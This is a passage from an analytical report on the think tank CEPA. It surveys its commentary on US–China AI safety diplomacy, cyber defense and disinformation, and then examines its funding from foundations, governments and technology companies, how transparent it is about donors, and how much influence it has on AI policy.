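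It is unclear whether China would comply. Elly Rostoum, in the same CEPA article, points to the mid-2010s deal in which the two countries agreed to stop hacking each other, and says that whatever force it had is "pretty much gone now". This example is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the 2015 agreement covered the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain and never banned espionage in general. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about AI, arguing that China is extremely unlikely to accept limits on its ability to catch up, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably break it. On this view, Washington must first change China's incentives. One option CFR considers is to loosen export controls on chips and hope that Beijing then complies.

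In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that a workable pact needs warning signs that both sides recognize and restraints that someone can enforce, rather than trust. Her argument has some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites despite their deep distrust.

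It is much harder to tell from outside what an AI model can do, or whether a company is secretly training a better one, than to count missiles. Wagman's proposal does not require goodwill, but each side would still need to know whether the other had slowed AI development. CFR and Wagman mainly disagree about whether that is possible. An agreement covering large data centers would be easier to check than one covering research.

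Biological weapons are an even harder case. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* calls proposals for an international agreement on this use of AI "disconnected from reality". The 1972 convention against biological weapons gives some reason for pessimism, since it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program after signing it. Neither government can recall an open-weight model once people around the world have downloaded it, so any limits would also have to apply before release. But an engineered epidemic would spread across borders, so both governments have a selfish reason to prevent one.

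Some analysts want cooperation short of a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course. The newsletter ChinaTalk suggests that Washington ask companies and experts which safety efforts would suffer without the other government, what early warning signs the latest open-weight models show, and which industry practices both governments could endorse. It also reports the hawks' objection that China has an incentive to concede very little and that long negotiations delay policy changes. That objection is weaker against parallel work, since neither country would need to wait for the other.

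CEPA's *What Counts as Safe AI?* looks instead to the market, observing that companies and their customers are moving ahead without governments, which are struggling to agree on safety standards. Customers can insist on products that work reliably and keep their data private, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as an attack that someone else plans with the same model. Private standards are therefore a poor substitute for an agreement on the risks that worry Amodei and Otto most.

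### What the Trump–Xi summit produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed on an AI "incident line" for emergencies, according to García Herrero. They also extended their trade truce by two months and promised to meet again in China within that time. García Herrero concludes that neither government intends to slow down, and that Europe has no part in the conversation.

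Allison had predicted the result well, saying that the best realistic outcome was a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. An incident line could help if an AI system caused damage in one country and the other suspected an attack, but it does not restrict what either side builds.

Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thinks the summit may be remembered as a "fatal blunder". He blames the AI industry as well as the two governments for choosing ceremony over action. The CEPA fellows correctly predicted what the leaders would do, but that doesn't settle whether the leaders could or should have done more.

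### Cyber defense, the military and disinformation

Bandwidth articles on cybersecurity generally favor a larger role for private companies. CEPA's *Fighting AI with AI* argues that governments need companies' help to contain AI-powered threats. *Unleashing Private Hackers to Fight Cybercriminals* supports the Trump administration in encouraging American companies to carry out cyberattacks, but urges caution. After the hack of Hugging Face, another article warned against hasty judgments that might cripple cyber defense. These views are consistent with *Tech 2030*'s cybersecurity advice to NATO members.

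Private attacks require the most caution. Criminals often work through other people's computers, so a company that strikes back may hit a hospital or a foreign government's network. A government would then have to deal with the consequences of an attack it had not ordered.

Another Bandwidth article, *Who Holds the Switch?* (September 2026), argues that private companies, led by the satellite internet provider Starlink, dominate crucial communications technology and are upending governments' control of their own militaries. Anyone who holds this view and also welcomes private cyberattacks should explain which military functions companies should be allowed to perform. The problem is worse for European armies, which often depend on a company that answers to a different government.

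Bandwidth also treats disinformation as partly an AI problem. CEPA's *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (August 2026) argues that Russia is using Chinese AI to spread lies about the war. Russian use of Chinese models would not by itself show that Beijing is helping, because anyone can download an open-weight model without the developer knowing. Proof of Chinese involvement would require evidence of something more, such as special access or technical support. The use of AI also does not show that the lies are working, which depends on how many people see and believe them.

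## Who pays for CEPA, and how much influence does it have?

CEPA is a small organization funded by donations. According to its tax filings on ProPublica, it took in about $5.7 million in 2022 and $3.7 million in 2023, and all of the 2023 revenue came from contributions. The nonprofit database Kindora lists revenue and expenses of $5.1 million each for 2024, the latest year available. By comparison, Brookings had operating revenue of more than $94 million in one recent year, according to the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*.

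The drop in 2023 may look worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year a donor promises it. But CEPA did spend $1.3 million more than it took in that year, and its net assets fell to $1.8 million, less than five months of spending. At the end of 2019, its net assets were only $4,467. With so little in reserve, CEPA needs its donors to keep giving.

### Foundations and governments

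The largest donor on record is the Hirsch Family Foundation, presumably the foundation of CEPA's chairman, Larry Hirsch. The grants database Grantable lists $5.04 million in gifts from the foundation for 2020 to 2024, but that total is almost certainly too high because it appears to count some payments twice. Grantable shows four "semi annual" payments in both 2023 and 2024, all in identical pairs. Another database, Granted AI, lists the 2023 payments once each, although it repeats some other donors' grants. Counting each pair once brings the foundation's total to $3.62 million, or about 15% of CEPA's revenue over the five years.

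The other large donors to CEPA that Grantable lists for the period are the Poses Family Foundation ($1.55 million), the Smith Richardson Foundation ($1 million), the National Endowment for Democracy ($499,000) and the Sarah Scaife Foundation ($427,000). Scaife is known for supporting conservative causes. The Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of George Soros's network, gave $350,000 in 2022, so CEPA's money does not all come from one political camp.

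None of the listed purposes for these grants includes technology, and many of the grants are for general support. CEPA's newest large grant, a three-year award from the Carnegie Corporation of New York in June 2026, is for building a coalition of European civil society groups against Russian disinformation and illicit finance.

Without the double counting, Grantable's entries add up to about $8 million, a third of CEPA's revenue for the five years. Most of the rest probably came from companies, individuals and governments. Fidelity's charitable fund is a major source, according to an AI-generated summary on Impala, another database. People can give through such funds without appearing on a public list, so some individual donors may be impossible to trace.

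The US government has also paid for some of CEPA's work. Granted AI lists 25 State Department awards worth $2.35 million and two from the Defense Department worth $343,000. These totals probably cover several years, since Impala reports that government grants made up less than 5% of CEPA's revenue in 2024.

### Corporate donors

Technology companies' funding of CEPA is harder to establish. Liberty Nation, the conservative site that attacked CEPA over the DSA, reported in March 2025 that CEPA's list of supporters for fiscal year 2025 included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also reported that Apple, Google and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had sponsored the 2024 CEPA Forum.

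Liberty Nation is a hostile source, but other evidence supports parts of its account. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, names Google, Amazon Web Services and the arms companies Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems as funders in its profile, *Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA)*. CEPA also appears to be on Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which covers the groups that get the most substantial contributions from the company's US government affairs and public policy team. If so, Google's money comes from the team that deals with lawmakers, and the company presumably expects it to serve its policy goals in some way.

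CEPA's own supporters page is less informative. In its text, CEPA thanks individuals, corporations, foundations and governments without naming any, though the names may appear as logos. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, CEPA lists its supporters but does not disclose specific amounts. Readers therefore cannot tell from public sources whether the five technology companies provide 5% or 40% of CEPA's budget.

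Other think tanks that take money from the same companies disclose more than CEPA does. Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) puts Google and the Chinese mission to the EU in the €101,000 to €250,000 band. The Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* page puts Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in its 30–50K band, although two of the centre's donors remain anonymous. CEPA could publish similar bands without losing donations, unless some donors insist on secrecy.

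Companies and executives can also pay for closer contact. CEPA's donation page, *Support Now*, mentions corporate membership programs. CEPA also has a Business Leadership Council, whose members help with fundraising and get quarterly briefings and invitations to private dinners with "global leaders". Founding members are also invited to the annual meeting of the International Leadership Council, the group of former heads of state and senior ministers that produced *Tech 2030*. The Business Leadership Council's membership page lists individuals without their companies. One founding member, George Casey, is also listed as a CEPA director in its 2023 tax filing.

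Such arrangements are common in Washington. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* describes how the Wilson Center offered private discussions with its program directors to donors who gave $100,000 a year. This access gives donors more chances than other people have to make their case to a report's authors, though it doesn't let them dictate what the report recommends.

### Do the donors shape the work?

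The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, has done much of the recent research on this question. Its funding brief describes three ways donors can affect research. Donors can censor it directly, staff can censor themselves to avoid losing money, or an organization can hire and promote people who already agree with its funders. The third is the hardest to detect. Quincy draws on interviews that researchers Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas conducted with think tank staff and grant managers who work on nuclear weapons. One grant manager told them that recipients know they might not get more money if they are "very disloyal".

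Those interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but they were about a different field. Quincy itself says that its funding data do not imply "any sort of causation", since donors may choose organizations that already share their views.

Quincy also scores think tanks on transparency, out of five stars. It asks whether a think tank publishes a list of donors, whether the list is free of anonymous donors who gave $10,000 or more, and whether it is updated every year. It also asks whether the list gives exact amounts, which earns two stars, or at least sorts donors into four or more bands by amount. CEPA appears to publish a donor list but not exact amounts. Unless it publishes bands somewhere, it could get at most three stars, which Quincy would call partially transparent. That is better than many of its peers, since about 40% of the 75 think tanks in Quincy's database disclose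 no donors at all, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

Quincy does not appear to have scored CEPA. CEPA is not among the 25 organizations listed as recent additions to the Think Tank Funding Tracker or the 33 in Quincy's 2023 study of the Ukraine debate. A score would reveal little about funding from the technology companies, because the tracker covers only money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors.

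The companies have a clear interest in the subjects CEPA covers. SOMO estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the same five that Liberty Nation found on CEPA's list, together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. A Financial Times analysis, summarized by the Greek outlet Proto Thema, found that large technology companies had raised their donations to four other Washington think tanks from at least $625,000 in 2017–18 to at least $1.2 million in 2019–20. The companies were promoting the argument that stricter competition rules would benefit China. *Tech 2030* similarly warns that a Europe held back by its own rules leaves more room for China.

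CEPA says in a notice on its website that it "maintains a strict intellectual independence policy across all its projects and publications". It does not explain there whether donors may see drafts or what authors must declare. The Centre for European Reform is more specific in its integrity statement, which forbids researchers from lobbying for particular donors and requires staff to declare significant outside work.

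*Tech 2030* is the weakest point in CEPA's defense. The report advises the EU to be very careful about fining American technology companies, but it contains no statement about funding. It discloses Molly Montgomery's posts at Meta and on CEPA's board, but gives special thanks to eight other people, including former Google executive Nicklas Lundblad, without naming their employers. In its 2023 study, the Quincy Institute recommended that think tanks disclose, in the publication itself, any money from organizations with a financial stake in the subject. That disclosure would have helped readers judge the report's advice on fines.

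### The charge that companies fund censorship

Liberty Nation makes nearly the opposite accusation. It says that CEPA defends European speech rules, and that Google and Meta fund it because they are eager to help build a "corporate-government censorship machine". It cites Bologa's article on the DSA and a 2022 article in which Echikson and Lucinda Creighton, another CEPA fellow, called the law a "positive step".

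This theory fits badly with what the companies do. The DSA exposes them to large fines, and they spend heavily to influence EU rules. Liberty Nation points out that Google and Meta signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation, but a company may sign a code because it expects something stricter if it refuses. The site also treats signed articles as CEPA's position, and it is careless with quotations. It quotes Echikson as writing that the DSA marked a turning point away from "unbridled Internet freedom", then repeats the quotation without "unbridled", which makes him sound hostile to internet freedom in general.

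If donors controlled CEPA's work, its authors would rarely take positions that hurt those donors. The table compares some positions CEPA and its authors have taken with the interests of the five technology companies.

| Position | Source | Does it suit the technology donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Be very careful about fines under the DMA and DSA | *Tech 2030* | Yes |
| Reconsider national taxes on digital services | *Tech 2030* | Yes |
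| Do not shut out foreign suppliers for the sake of digital sovereignty | *Tech 2030* | Yes |
| Build data centers faster | Echikson | Yes |
| Check access to Western AI for security risks, including from company research in China | *Tech 2030* | No, for companies with research there |
| Use early fines or interim orders under the DSA | Bologa | No |
| Forbid American laboratories from fully automating AI research | Otto | No, for those that develop AI |
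| Welcome Chinese competition that could break up oligopolies | Dans | No |

The table is evidence against direct control, at least over signed articles. Bologa called for early fines on platforms while, according to Liberty Nation, Meta and Google were funding her employer. But most of the positions that suit the donors come from the institutional report, and most of the positions that don't suit them come from individual authors. A donor who cared about CEPA's influence would probably be more concerned with the report than with the signed articles.

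Another explanation is that CEPA has argued for close ties between the United States and Europe since long before it had a technology program. Anyone who puts those ties first has reason to oppose fines that would anger Washington. Disinformation is a more revealing case because CEPA's traditional concerns conflict there. Its long opposition to Russian influence would favor firm use of the DSA, but *Tech 2030* recommended caution, which suits both the alliance with Washington and the companies. The funding may have made that position easier to take, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

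### Visibility and influence

In her anniversary letter, Polyakova celebrates "20 years of policy impact". The strongest evidence for this concerns CEPA's access to officials. CEPA (2025) listed Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, and Chrissy Houlahan, a member of the US House of Representatives, among the speakers at its technology and security conference that October, along with executives from Amazon, Airbus and the defense company Anduril. The conference program covered trade, drones and the "building blocks" of AI. At its 2025 awards dinner, CEPA honored Kristersson, the former NATO commander Christopher Cavoli and the chief executive of Bank of America.

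Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson appeared at CEPA's conference in October, and few organizations with a budget of $5 million can attract a prime minister. His appearance cannot explain his position on the AI Act, because he had already called for a pause in the act that summer. A company can also benefit from the conference without changing CEPA's research. Amazon, reportedly a donor, had its head of US trade policy on the same speaker list as Kristersson, although CEPA may well have invited Amazon without a donation.

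CEPA also has at least one contact in the European Parliament, Eva Maydell, who advised on *Tech 2030*. She belongs to the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, and could help CEPA reach other lawmakers who vote on AI rules, though the known advice went from her to CEPA.

CEPA has a more direct route to influence when its people move into government. Mitchell went from CEPA's presidency to the State Department in 2017. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's top policy official in 2025, appears in CEPA's 2019 and 2020 filings on ProPublica, with pay of $250,000 in 2020. The filing lists him as a senior fellow of the Marathon Initiative, a separate group he founded with Mitchell. Both men work on defense and diplomacy, and Mitchell left government before CEPA's technology work grew to its present size. In the technology program, the best-known moves have been in the other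 direction, with Lewis and Galante joining after careers in government.

CEPA also says on its contact page that its experts feature widely in American and international media, and Axios did quote Bütikofer on the trade dispute. Press quotations show that journalists find an expert useful. Testimony to a legislature would show that lawmakers wanted to hear from CEPA. A citation in an official document would be stronger evidence of influence, since it would show that officials had at least read the work, although officials can also cite work to justify a decision they have already made.

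CEPA's most plausible effect on AI policy is the delay to the AI Act. In September 2025, *Tech 2030* urged Europe to adapt how it implemented the law, and the Commission proposed changes two months later. But CEPA noted in the report that there was already talk of "pausing" the Act, and several governments had asked for changes before the report was published. The delay would probably have happened without CEPA. Polyakova's review of 2025 lists CEPA's reports and policy ideas but does not credit them with any specific change in AI law. No public evidence shows that CEPA's work led to any decision on AI in Washington or Brussels.
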